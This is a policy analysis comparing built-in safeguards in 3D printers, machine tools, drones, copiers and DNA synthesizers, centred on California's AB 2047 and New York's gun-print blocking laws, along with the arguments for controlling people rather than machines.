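California's law, AB 2047, was at first the stricter of the two but ended up weaker than the other. The legislature passed it on August 31, 2026, and the governor approved it on September 26. The final votes were 30–10 in the Senate (Stevenson, 2026, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*) and 60–18 in the Assembly.

The duty depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards for many industries. From July 1, 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology in 3D printers. The duty applies only if the department also finds that the standard demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. After that finding,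 the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards, and the sales ban starts one year after that.

If ASTM has published no standard by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to make further determinations. The wording does not clearly forbid it from acting on a standard published later. Commentators have nonetheless treated a missed deadline as the end of the law, and in practice it may be.

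The dates are therefore much less certain than New York's. If a suitable standard were ready for a first check in July 2027 and the department took its full two years, the ban would begin in mid-2030. A standard published just before the 2029 cut-off would delay the start to mid-2032.

Drafts on CalMatters show that the bill Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February would have had the state certify detection algorithms and issue a notice of compliance for each printer model. In May the Assembly amended the bill to remove certification and rely on manufacturers to attest that their printers complied.

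The June 15 version still had fixed dates. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Department of Justice would publish performance standards by September 2028, manufacturers would submit attestations by March 2029, and the department would list the models with complete attestations by June 2029. Sales of other printers would become illegal on December 1, 2029. This version also mentioned ASTM, but only as one body whose standards the department could adopt. Disabling a check to make guns would have been a misdemeanor.

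That offense appears to have been removed in July. On August 17 the Senate replaced the schedule with the wait for ASTM. Judging by the official digest, this version had no sales ban and required only guidance. The ban returned on August 28, three days before the final votes, along with an exemption for printers that make only film and theater props. The June version's penalties and detailed requirements for detection algorithms did not return.

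| | New York | California, June draft | California, as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines covered | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Printers | Printers |
| Who sets the standard | The state, advised by a working group | Department of Justice | Department of Justice, once ASTM has published a standard |
| Start of the sales ban | About mid-2029 if each step takes the full time | December 1, 2029 | Roughly mid-2030 to mid-2032, if at all |
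| Main exemptions | Gunsmiths with state and federal licenses | Law enforcement and military, several engineering industries, prop studios, private resale of older printers | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| Public list of compliant models | No | Yes | No |

California's law appears not to cover computer-controlled mills, because it takes its definition of a printer from an existing part of the Civil Code that lists milling machines and printers separately.

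The final version of AB 2047 is stricter on industrial printers than the June draft, which exempted printers made and sold exclusively for aerospace, biomedical, automotive and some other engineering companies. Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing news site that opposed the bill, noted the removal of this exemption in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). The department can create new exceptions by regulation, so manufacturers of industrial printers will probably ask it to restore theirs.

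Secondhand printers are in a similar position. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, and nobody will have to add a check to a printer they already own. However, once the ban starts, the act makes it unlawful to sell any printer without a check. The June draft exempted private sales of older printers, but the final text does not. Unless the department restores that exception, someone who bought a printer without a check in 2026 could keep using it but could not lawfully resell it.

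There is little sign that ASTM has begun work. Fabbaloo wrote on August 21 that ASTM had nothing on the subject, and in September Stevenson thought it very unlikely to issue a standard. Neither article cites a statement from ASTM. The organization already has a committee on additive manufacturing and takes proposals for new standards, so a software vendor or a campaign group could ask it to start. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the bill, has an obvious reason to do so. Everytown welcomed the final version in *Leading the Way California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation*, which describes the same dependence on ASTM.

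Fabbaloo speculates that senators doubted the technology but did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill, so they passed the decision to someone else. The amendments fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that legislators wanted evidence that the technology was feasible before setting a deadline.

New York's requirement goes ahead unless a group of experts finds it infeasible, while California's starts only after an outside standard shows that it is feasible. New York's ban still needs rules, so neither ban takes effect if nobody acts further. But New York's agencies are legally required to act, and ASTM is not. New York could also end up shaping California's rules, because the California act lets the department borrow standards from another state's government, but only after ASTM has started the process.

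In the meantime, safeguards on printers are voluntary. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has written to several leading manufacturers. According to Everytown, Creality responded by banning uploads of gun files to its cloud service, and Bragg asked Flashforge to install software that detects the shapes of common gun parts and blocks them. Creality's ban, like Thingiverse's screening of uploads, is not built into the printer, so users can bypass it on any printer that accepts files from a memory card.

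### Machine tools

A computer-controlled mill can make parts for engines, medical implants, missiles or centrifuges. Governments have mostly relied on export controls to prevent harmful uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists machine tools by features such as how accurately they position the cutting tool and how many axes they can move at once. A manufacturer generally needs a license to export a listed machine, and the licensing authority considers who the buyer is and what they plan to make.

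Export licensing can fail because machine tools last for decades and can be moved. A buyer with a good reputation might get a license and later sell the machine to someone who would never have received one. Japan has been especially alert to illegal exports since the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers, in breach of Western export controls.

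Relocation detection responds to this problem by letting the manufacturer confirm the new location and user before a moved machine can run again. DMG Mori, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, fits it to some of its machines and warns customers about it in its product brochures. Customers must contact the company before moving such a machine, and DMG Mori reserves the right to refuse to restart it if doing so could break export law. Other Japanese manufacturers use similar devices.

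The feature helps enforce an export license after the sale. The license is granted for one buyer at one address, so when the machine is moved, someone has to decide again whether to approve it. The device cannot distinguish smuggling from a factory rearranging its floor, so it stops the machine in both cases and leaves the decision to the manufacturer's staff. This is practical for an expensive machine that moves once every few years, but it would be impractical for a drone, which moves every time it is used.

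Relocation detection also does not restrict what the machine makes while it stays in place, so an approved customer can run any job on it. If New York's law takes effect as written, computer-controlled mills sold there will need a check that examines every file.

### Drones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, says it introduced its first geofencing in 2013, with no-fly zones around airports. Small drones had become cheap enough for people with no knowledge of aviation to buy, and regulators had few rules for them. In January 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, the company added a no-fly zone over central Washington.

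The version that DJI introduced later that year, called GEO, had several levels. The drone's response depended on the type of zone:

- In a warning zone, the app displayed a message and the pilot could carry on.
- In an authorization zone, the drone stayed on the ground until the pilot logged in to a verified account and accepted responsibility for the flight.
- In a restricted zone, such as the area close to a major airport's runways, it would not take off at all unless DJI had approved the flight.

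A DJI drone that reached the edge of a restricted zone in flight would stop there. To get DJI's approval to enter, pilots with a legitimate reason, such as inspecting an airport building, had to send evidence that the relevant authority had given permission. This meant a private manufacturer was reviewing permits that aviation authorities had already granted. It also delayed emergency services and commercial pilots who were entitled to fly.

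DJI began replacing the system in Europe in January 2024, starting with the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. It extended the change to the remaining EU countries a year later and announced it for the United States on January 13, 2025. In the United States, the former restricted zones became "enhanced warning zones", which the company aligned with maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app now warns the pilot, who can acknowledge the warning and take off.

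DJI explained that it had adopted geofencing voluntarily while regulators were still catching up, and that aviation rules place final responsibility on the operator. The timing drew criticism because a small drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles four days earlier. The collision cannot have prompted the policy, however, since the European rollout had started a year before it. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, called the change a remarkable shift in safety strategy and thought it would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. His concern is fair, because a warning is enough for a pilot who made an honest mistake and reads it, but does not stop one who taps through it.

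DJI could easily remove the check because no American or European rule required it. The rules mostly require information for or about the pilot.

In the European Union, Regulation 2019/945 requires "geo-awareness" in drones of classes C1, C2 and C3, which cover many of the models above 250 grams. Member states publish digital maps of restricted zones, and the drone must detect a possible breach and alert the pilot in time to avoid it. Manufacturers may also add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, as long as this does not make the flight less safe, but they do not have to. The same classes must also have Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity, its position and the pilot's position by radio during flight.

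British rules derive from the EU's and include geo-awareness for the equivalent classes. Britain introduced its own class marks on January 1, 2026, and most classes of newly marked drones have needed Remote ID since then. Older drones, and most others that weigh at least 100 grams and carry a camera, will need it from January 2028.

The United States does not require geo-awareness in ordinary small drones. It relies on Remote ID, a rule that makes most drones that need FAA registration broadcast an identifier. Compliance has been compulsory since September 2023, although the FAA held off enforcing the rule until March 2024. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a registered owner.

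The American rule contains one real interlock: a drone built to the Remote ID standard must test its broadcasting equipment before takeoff and be unable to take off if the equipment is not working. This is easy for a machine to verify because it depends only on the state of a transmitter. The interlock does not check the purpose or place of the flight, so it does not stop a drone that is broadcasting properly from taking off next to a prison or an airport.

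China has kept the older approach of electronic fences. Its compulsory national standard for civil drones, in force since June 2024, requires them along with remote identification. The technology to block a flight has existed for more than ten years, so Western regulators' preference for warnings is a choice about who should be responsible for the flight.

### Banknotes

Copiers and image software have blocked the reproduction of banknotes since long before 3D printers, machine tools or drones had any checks. By the 1990s, color copiers were good enough to tempt people with no counterfeiting skills, and manufacturers began to build in circuits that detected banknotes. Most users learned of this only by accident. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a small pattern of five circles, printed on many currencies, stopped a color copier from copying the page.

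In January 2004, Adobe acknowledged that the latest version of its image editor, Photoshop, contained a banknote detector, after customers found that it would not open their scans of banknotes. Two months later, a group of central banks announced the Counterfeit Deterrence System. They had developed the detector and supplied it to hardware and software companies, which adopted it voluntarily without fully knowing how it worked. The central banks said it could not track people's computer use.

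The system for detecting banknotes has lasted for more than twenty years, partly because central banks can print a mark on their notes that machines can detect. Gun parts have no such mark, and the people who publish gun designs have no reason to add one, so a check in a 3D printer must identify gun parts by shape alone.

The banks also needed relatively few companies to cooperate. A handful of firms made most color copiers, and Photoshop dominated professional image editing. These companies lost little by agreeing, since few of their customers had a reason to copy money. The 3D printer industry is larger and more scattered, and many printers run open-source firmware that anyone can modify.

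Even so, the detector blocks some lawful work. American law allows color illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and either much smaller or much larger than real notes, but software that recognizes a scanned note cannot detect what size a designer will print it. Photoshop's refusal message directs users to a website explaining each country's rules, and some central banks supply images of their notes to people with a legitimate use for them.

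## The case for building the check into the machine

In *Printing Violence* (2025), Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's printer law, cites banknote detection as a precedent for checks in 3D printers. The fullest case for checks in DNA synthesizers is NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. IFP and the sponsors of S. 3741 make similar arguments. The biosecurity groups and Everytown agree on a lot, but they have very different ideas of how much harm one misuser could do and how skilled that person would be.

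### Every job goes through the machine

Everytown thinks the "single most effective step" lawmakers can take against printed guns is to target the printing process, because other controls are weak and anyone with a file still needs a printer. Delaware and New Jersey ban distributing files for printing guns, and California allows lawsuits against people who distribute them, but the files are easy to copy. Everytown cites research by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who in 2023 found more than 1,000 gun designs in 2,100 places online. Six states ban unlicensed people from printing guns, which is hard to enforce because the printing happens in private.

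The argument is especially strong for the most common type of printed gun in the United States. Its maker prints only the frame or receiver, the part that federal law regulates, and legally buys the other parts without a background check. The printer may then be the only point where anyone could stop the gun from being made.

Many of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed worried about a secondhand market for synthesizers. A check built into the machine stays with it when it is resold.

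However, a synthesizer controls less of the process than a printer does. A person would need more than DNA to make a pathogen, and nearly all the experts said major technical hurdles would remain. A few thought that anyone able to overcome those hurdles could get the DNA without a benchtop machine. If they are right, a check on benchtop machines adds little unless mail-order suppliers screen too, which is a good reason for S. 3741 to cover both.

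### From a few suppliers to many users

In 2023 nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers, most of which screened their orders. Carter and colleagues expected benchtop machines to move some of this production into laboratories where nobody had to screen anything. This had already happened with the older chemical machines, whose manufacturers cannot see which sequences their customers make, and many of those customers insist on secrecy.

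The newer machines could be easier to oversee. DNA Script's and Telesis's machines both required the manufacturer to have access to the sequences, and some enzymatic machines may run only on the manufacturer's patented cartridges. Production can therefore spread to many laboratories while the manufacturer keeps some control. But that control depends on a business model that a competitor could undercut by promising confidentiality. Carter and colleagues feared that some manufacturers would do so unless they had strong incentives not to.

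It is also unclear how soon there will be many users. Carter and colleagues thought machines that make 5,000 to 7,000 bases were very likely within two to five years, so by 2028 at the latest. Forecasters working with IFP a year and a half later were a little more cautious about the date and expected only a few dozen sales by 2030. Most experts in the NTI study thought well-funded laboratories would be the main users for the foreseeable future. Such laboratories often share one machine among many researchers and have dedicated staff to run it, which limits opportunities for misuse.

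A couple of the experts wanted to prevent the shift, either by subsidizing central suppliers or by having governments sell DNA to legitimate researchers so cheaply that few would want their own machine. Carter and colleagues instead recommended extending the suppliers' screening to the new machines.

Licensed gun dealers have a role like that of DNA suppliers, since they must run a background check before each sale. Everytown counts more than 5 million sales that the national system has blocked. But gun production has already spread to people with 3D printers, who can avoid the dealer, and a reliable entry-level printer costs as little as $250.

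Everytown sees a warning in the history of ghost guns, which are homemade guns without serial numbers. Until recently, most people built them from mail-order kits. A 2022 federal rule applied the requirements for finished guns to many of these kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Police recoveries of guns made from Polymer80 kits fell 43% between 2022 and 2024 (Everytown, 2025). Polymer80, which had been the largest kit maker, closed in 2024 after lawsuits and new regulation (Smoking Gun, *Glock Named Top Maker of Crime Guns Recovered in U.S. Cities*).

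Everytown believes that people who would once have bought kits are now turning to printers. The kit rule worked through the companies that sold the kits. A gun printed at home may have no seller, so the nearest equivalent to the kit company is the company that sold the printer.

### What the figures on printed guns count

Everytown's main evidence for this shift is a count of printed guns that police recovered in 20 US cities. The count rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). Everytown describes this as an increase of 1,000%, or nearly that, but the increase was 916%, to about ten times as many guns.

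In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Nick Suplina, Everytown's head of law and policy, compared the trend to the early years of kit-built guns. He described recoveries in certain major cities as "doubling or tripling year over year". The 20-city total grew more slowly, by an average of 79% a year.

Everytown's full dataset has 349,322 crime guns from 52 cities over about five years. If the 20 cities are typical of the 52, printed guns were only roughly 1% of the guns their police recovered in 2024. These cities may not be representative of the areas served by the nearly 18,000 police departments in the United States.

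Everytown defines crime guns as guns recovered in connection with crimes, so the count can include guns that nobody fired. A single raid can also greatly change totals this low. In 2026 police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, according to Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026). That is almost as many as all 20 cities combined recorded in 2020.

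Some of the growth may have come from officers getting better at identifying printed guns and more careful about recording them. The Justice Department's inspector general called for better tracking in December 2021, partway through the period. New cities joining the dataset did not inflate the trend, because Everytown used only cities with five years of data. But Everytown describes the data as "nascent", and outsiders cannot easily check the count because the cities submitted their data exclusively to Everytown.

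Still, I would be surprised if better recognition explained a tenfold rise, and other evidence points the same way.

 Schaufelbühl and colleagues, working from media and police reports worldwide, found 13 times as many incidents in 2020–2022 as in the previous three years.

These figures are not enough to determine how many of the guns a built-in check would have prevented, because they don't include which printers made the guns or whether the owners would otherwise have found guns elsewhere. Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told WYSU that printed guns have been less significant where other guns are easier to get, and are spreading fastest where gun laws are strongest. This suggests that a check would do the most good in states like New York and California, where someone who cannot print a gun has fewer other ways to get one.

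### Preventing harm that punishment cannot undo

The biosecurity groups worry most about a single successful attack that is catastrophic. IFP notes that Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda and others have wanted to kill on a very large scale, and that several such attackers attempted or seriously considered using biological weapons. The threat of prison does little to deter such attackers, and prosecution after a pandemic has begun comes too late. The U.S. Senate bill reflects the same concern by making suppliers give priority to sequences that could create pathogens with pandemic potential.

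The number of people who could do this is much less certain. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), estimates that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses, and warns of a pandemic worse than Covid-19. IFP cites a lecture by the molecular biologist John Glass about a new postdoctoral researcher who knew almost nothing about virology and made a virus from synthetic DNA in seven days. However, she was a trained scientist in an expert's laboratory, so her situation was very different from that of an amateur working alone.

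The experts Carter and colleagues consulted mostly stressed how difficult the work would be. That is compatible with ARI's estimate if the 100,000 are mainly trained scientists. But trained scientists are the hardest people for a check to stop, because they can have real credentials and a plausible reason for an order. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker may look just like a legitimate researcher.

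Everytown argues for prevention because printed guns are hard to trace. A serial number lets police trace a gun to its first buyer, and a printed gun usually has none. Someone who prints guns to sell also leaves fewer records than someone who buys them from dealers or orders parts by mail. Laws against making or selling these guns deter people only if they expect to get caught, so Everytown wants to stop the guns from being made.

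### Slowing people down

None of the biosecurity groups expects a check to stop everyone. Carter and colleagues call the available measures "speed bumps". Screening each sequence would force an attacker to learn to defeat the check as well as to do the biology, and it would warn an honest researcher who requested something dangerous by mistake. IFP thinks the first safeguards are unlikely to stop the most advanced attackers it considers, who have budgets of up to $100,000, if they have continuous access to the machine.

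Everytown is more ambitious and wants laws that make it "impossible" to print a gun. But its best examples are people a modest check might stop, such as teenagers with no other way to get a gun and students using printers at schools and libraries. Its other examples would be harder to stop. A 14-year-old in Detroit was allegedly running a gun-making business from home, and the San Jose teenager had two printers. People who make many guns have good reason to spend time getting around a check, and each can supply many buyers.

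The value of an imperfect check therefore depends on the kind of harm. A check that stops nine in ten attempts to print a gun could prevent most of the harm, provided the people it stops do not get guns elsewhere. For pathogens, the same success rate might prevent very little, because the remaining attempt probably comes from the most skilled person, who was already the most likely to succeed. The biosecurity case is strongest if many people could manage the biology but not hacking the equipment, though nobody has a good estimate of how many such people there are.

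### What the advocates want

| Advocate | Voluntary adoption | Condition of sale | Check on every job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carter and colleagues | Yes, as a first step | Yes, for machines that make 200 bases or more | Yes, by the manufacturer where feasible |
| IFP | Incentives for sellers that screen | Yes, a security certificate | Yes, through a central server |
| Sponsors of S. 3741 | No | Yes, sellers must follow federal rules | Unclear |
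| Everytown | Yes, until laws pass | Yes | Yes, by an algorithm |

Carter and colleagues wanted governments to issue voluntary guidance first and plan for binding rules within two years. That deadline passed in May 2025, and as of November 2026 Congress had still not made screening mandatory for private buyers. Under their proposal, manufacturers would check each buyer, verify users periodically, and fully screen any secondhand owner before the machine would work for them. They would also clear each sequence before synthesis. A machine that could not contact its manufacturer would screen sequences locally, and the manufacturer would sell it only to institutions with their own biosafety oversight. Governments would certify compliance and help companies pay for it, while research funders and journals could require scientists to use machines from manufacturers that screen.

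IFP focuses more on the security of the machine. It would prohibit the sale of any model not certified by an independent body or a federal agency, much as medical devices need clearance before they go on sale. It also wants standard checks on people who buy machines or reagents, with stricter checks for those who intend to make sequences of concern. A tracking system modeled on the one for prescription drugs would record every transfer of reagents. IFP does not think the machine's own security is enough, because good security is useless if an attacker can easily pose as a scientist.

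The sponsors of S. 3741 say less about machines. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, Klobuchar argues that companies should know who their customers are and how they will use genetic material. The bill calls screening a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy, and NTI endorsed the bill as a near-term way to reduce risk. Its industry supporters include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA by mail. DNA Script and Telesis, whose benchtop machines the rules would cover, are not on the sponsors' list of endorsers.

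Everytown would accept voluntary adoption for now. It suggests that state and local governments buy only printers that can block gun prints, starting with those for schools and libraries. But it doubts that pressure on individual companies can change such a scattered industry, so it wants a ban on selling printers without a check. It also wants lawmakers to consider how to add checks to existing printers, which neither New York nor California requires, perhaps through routine firmware updates. Everytown thinks detection technology could block gun prints but acknowledges that it needs more development.

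These proposals differ in who or what approves a job. Under Everytown's plan, an algorithm would approve or block each print, and no official would need to know about it. Carter and colleagues would give the decision to the manufacturer, which could ask the customer about a suspicious sequence. Srimokla and Petrie (2026) go furthest, with a design for a synthesizer that will not run without a regulator's signature.

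## The case for controlling people and acts instead

Some critics of built-in checks accept the need to control dangerous uses, but would rather vet buyers, track supplies, identify operators and prosecute people who cause harm. Others object to any machine that enforces rules against its owner, however well the checks work. EFF makes both arguments about 3D printers, but someone could accept one and reject the other.

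### Holding drone pilots responsible

DJI argued for relying on the operator when it ended its no-fly zones in the United States. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, compared a drone to a Cessna, a light aircraft that lets its pilot fly anywhere. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), Welsh said that pilots have to know where flying is legal and that drone operators should too. DJI (2025) left enforcement to the aviation authorities, which now map restricted airspace and can use Remote ID to find offenders.

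DJI also argued that its own approval process delayed pilots who already had permission. LAANC, an automated system for controlled airspace near airports, could approve a flight instantly, but DJI's staff reviewed requests by hand. DJI had based its zones on international airport standards, which did not always match the FAA's maps (DJI, 2025). Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection often needed both approvals (DroneXL, 2025). Wayne Baker, who handles DJI's work with public safety agencies, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to send in permits. The harm is plausible but hard to measure, because DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death.

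It is just as hard to measure what the no-fly zones prevented. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" after the change in Europe, but gave no figures. ACLU's *Drones for Them Not Us* (2026), in which the American Civil Liberties Union opposes broad government powers to stop drones, calls flights with bad intent "extremely rare" and attributes nearly all unauthorized flights to cluelessness. If that is right, a simple block would have been enough to stop nearly all of these pilots. The choice between a block and a warning then depends mostly on how often careless pilots ignore warnings, and there seem to be no public figures on this.

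Holding pilots responsible also requires finding them. The drone that hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025 weighed under 250 grams and may not have needed to broadcast Remote ID, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. The FBI expected to have to "work backwards through investigative means". DJI helped investigators by giving them the owner's email address and shipping information, but only after the drone had damaged the plane. Police investigating a printed gun may have even fewer leads, because a printer does not broadcast an identifier.

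### Prosecuting people who make guns

Every state that has proposed print blocking already bans unlicensed gun production. EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) argues that people willing to break that law will also break a law against bypassing the blocking software. California also regulates sellers. If a company markets printers or mills to people who want to make guns and sells one without verifying the buyer, the law presumes a violation unless the company can show otherwise. This rule is much narrower than a check on every printer because it doesn't affect companies that sell printers for ordinary uses.

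Everytown replies that prohibition and deterrence have not been enough. Its statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists arrests between September 2025 and February 2026. A man arrested in Lucerne Valley with a 3D-printed assault rifle had previously pleaded guilty to making guns for a trafficker. In Santa Clara County, investigators arrested a man on probation for domestic violence who had a printer still running in a closet, two loaded weapons and 35 devices that convert guns to fire automatically. Police caught both men without any check on their printers, but only after the guns had been made.

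Some of the cases are weaker evidence for a printer check. Police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of which had obliterated serial numbers. A gun with an obliterated number once had one, so most of these guns probably came from factories, and a check on the printers would not have stopped their production.

### Checking buyers and tracking supplies

Because prosecution is a poor response to a pandemic, biosecurity proposals put more weight on controlling who can get a synthesizer. Under ASPR's companion guide, anyone who resells a benchtop machine that can make sequences of concern should vet the new owner, as the manufacturer vetted the first. Checking the person helps because a researcher's track record and employer provide at least some evidence of intent, which a sequence cannot.

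Machine makers could borrow the fairly settled method that DNA suppliers use to screen customers. In a 2026 study, Carter and colleagues compared four screening policies issued in 2024 and found that they largely agree on when to check a customer more closely, though only two mention government-issued identity documents. Even checking a name against a watchlist is difficult, because most countries have no sanctions list of their own and different people share names. For riskier orders, the forms that Carter and colleagues describe allow for video calls or the commercial identity services that financial companies use.

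Other proposals would add approvals. IFP would require benchtop users to get permission from a biosafety authority before making sequences of concern. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) suggests a second approver, preferably a biosafety officer, and personal user codes like those used in drug prescribing. Governments could also license everyone who obtains synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that this would severely restrict the market.

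A check at the sale still does not cover later use, which is its main weakness. Research groups often share purchasing accounts, and scientists commonly pass on genetic material without a formal agreement, as Rose and colleagues point out. Even a detailed institutional approval does not list every person who might work on a project or every sequence they might need.

Tracking reagents would partly fix this by repeating the check at every delivery. Manufacturers interviewed for *Screening State of Play* said that only they could supply the reagents for their machines. They could therefore refuse reagents to anyone who had stolen a machine or bought one secondhand without approval.

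*Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa, 2026) surveyed nine vendors and found that every standalone machine able to assemble at least 1,500 bases depends on its maker's own reagents. Rossa would require these machines to accept only cartridges they can authenticate, and estimates that the necessary chip would cost less than $10 per cartridge. This is preliminary work from a hackathon. The finding covers only three product lines, two of which are not yet on general sale, and Rossa extrapolated the cost from other industries. Still, some newer kits assemble DNA on ordinary laboratory equipment, and reagent controls could cover these where machine rules do not.

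Reagent sales give a rough idea of how much DNA a laboratory makes, but not which DNA. Controlling those sales works better for cutting off an unapproved owner than for catching misuse by an approved one. If the machine rejects unapproved cartridges, it contains an interlock, so this approach still relies partly on controls built into machines. One of Rossa's models is the toner cartridge that an office printer has to recognize before it will print, and EFF uses almost the same example as a warning.

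### Machines that police their owners

In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier compares print blocking to digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that companies use to control what customers do with films, music or devices. He thinks both make the mistake of "trying to prevent general-purpose computers from doing specific things". A general-purpose machine follows any valid instructions, so to block one use, the manufacturer has to keep some control over all the others after the sale. The owner has good reasons to want that control back.

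Banknote detection is the obvious counterexample, but EFF rejects the comparison because lawmakers define gun parts by what they do, so the list of banned shapes has to keep growing. Barros Farrar gives a better reply in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, arguing that laws have often changed behavior by removing the easy option. Supporters are betting that making guns somewhat harder to produce will discourage most would-be gunmakers. That answers the claim that blocking is useless, but not the claim that owners should control their own machines.

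EFF also expects file checks to turn into surveillance. Printers too weak to check files themselves would have to upload them, which EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) calls an unacceptable invasion of privacy. Even a check in the slicer would need to go online regularly for updates, and EFF worries that companies would collect files they were only supposed to scan. A business's prototypes could then reach the printer's manufacturer, a government or, after a data breach, anyone. Some people might also avoid printing controversial things if they thought someone was looking.

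A check does not have to work this way. The printer laws define blocking technology as something that evaluates files, not something that keeps them. In DNA synthesis, where customers have trade secrets to protect, SecureDNA already screens sequences in encrypted form without learning what they are, but no equivalent seems to be in use for 3D models. EFF points out that New York's working group does not have to include consumer safeguards in its standards, so privacy may depend on what the group chooses to recommend.

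The lock-in objection is harder to answer if a printer accepts files from only one approved program. The manufacturer could then charge for that program, support only its own plastic, or stop updating older printers so that customers have to replace them. If the company closed, the printer might stop working. Bambu Lab, a large manufacturer, has already released firmware updates that made it harder to use OrcaSlicer, an open-source slicer. The company made some accommodations after users protested, but EFF fears that a blocking law would give manufacturers a legal excuse to refuse them.

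Open-source developers have the most to lose. Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* predicted that their work would effectively stop because only major manufacturers could produce certified software. That fear was reasonable under the early bills, but California later dropped certification, and its June draft allowed for designs compatible with open-source software. EFF considered the change inadequate because volunteers would still have to add blocking that met an unclear standard. Small manufacturers would face a similar problem because they would have to build or license a detection algorithm and maintain it, with far fewer sales to cover the cost. A free detection program that anyone could add to their software would help both groups, but neither state's law appears to require one.

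Finally, EFF worries that a mechanism built to block guns will be used to block other things. It imagines Nintendo blocking a Pikachu toy, John Deere blocking a replacement part, and governments blocking political symbols or the 3D-printed whistles used in protests against US immigration enforcement. Barros Farrar reports no current plans to extend New York's check beyond firearms. A state would probably need a new law to make printers block political symbols, and that law would face a serious free-speech challenge. Copyright enforcement is a more realistic concern because companies could arrange it privately, much as central banks and software makers introduced banknote detection without telling most users. Legislators could reduce the risk by forbidding manufacturers to use the required check for anything except guns.

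These objections are weaker for DNA synthesizers. The machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, the owner is usually an institution with its own rules, and no large community of hobbyists modifies them. That could change if capable synthesizers became cheap enough for individuals to buy.

### Gun rights and code as speech

Gun-rights groups share EFF's doubts about the technology. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, says 3D-printing professionals believe that nobody can build what AB 2047 requires. These groups also object on constitutional grounds. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that the bill burdens tools with many lawful uses, effectively bans ordinary printers for most consumers, and conflicts with the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms.

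Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Bruen*, the government can restrict conduct that the Second Amendment's text covers only if it shows that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw little risk for AB 2047, because in *Heller* (2008) the court had described conditions on the commercial sale of guns as presumptively lawful, and the bill regulates machines that can make guns, not the guns themselves.

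The committee's argument is fairly strong in states that already ban unlicensed gun printing, because a challenger would probably have to defeat that ban first. A licensed gun manufacturer may have a better case in California, because the law enacted there, unlike New York's, has no exemption for license holders.

The free-speech objection raises the question of whether computer code counts as speech under the First Amendment. The committee's analysis summarizes five decisions, which do not apply a single test:

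| Case | Court and year | How the court treated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* | Ninth Circuit, 1999; opinion later withdrawn | Source code, which people write and read, is expressive, but object code, which computers read, is not |
| *Junger v. Daley* | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* | Second Circuit, 2001 | It matters whether the code communicates with a person or a computer |
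| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* | Third Circuit, 2026 | A challenger must show that the code has an expressive purpose or communicates ideas |
| *CTRLPew v. Chiu* | Federal district court in Florida, 2026 | There was too little evidence that the gun code was expressive |

The two 2026 decisions on gun files make a challenge harder. But the New Jersey case was about distributing files, which a blocking requirement does not prevent. Blocking restricts what a machine does with a file, and courts are least likely to treat that part of code as speech. The committee thought that making manufacturers install particular software might count as compelled speech, but considered the law unsettled. An artist whose printed work used gun parts to comment on gun culture might also have a claim.

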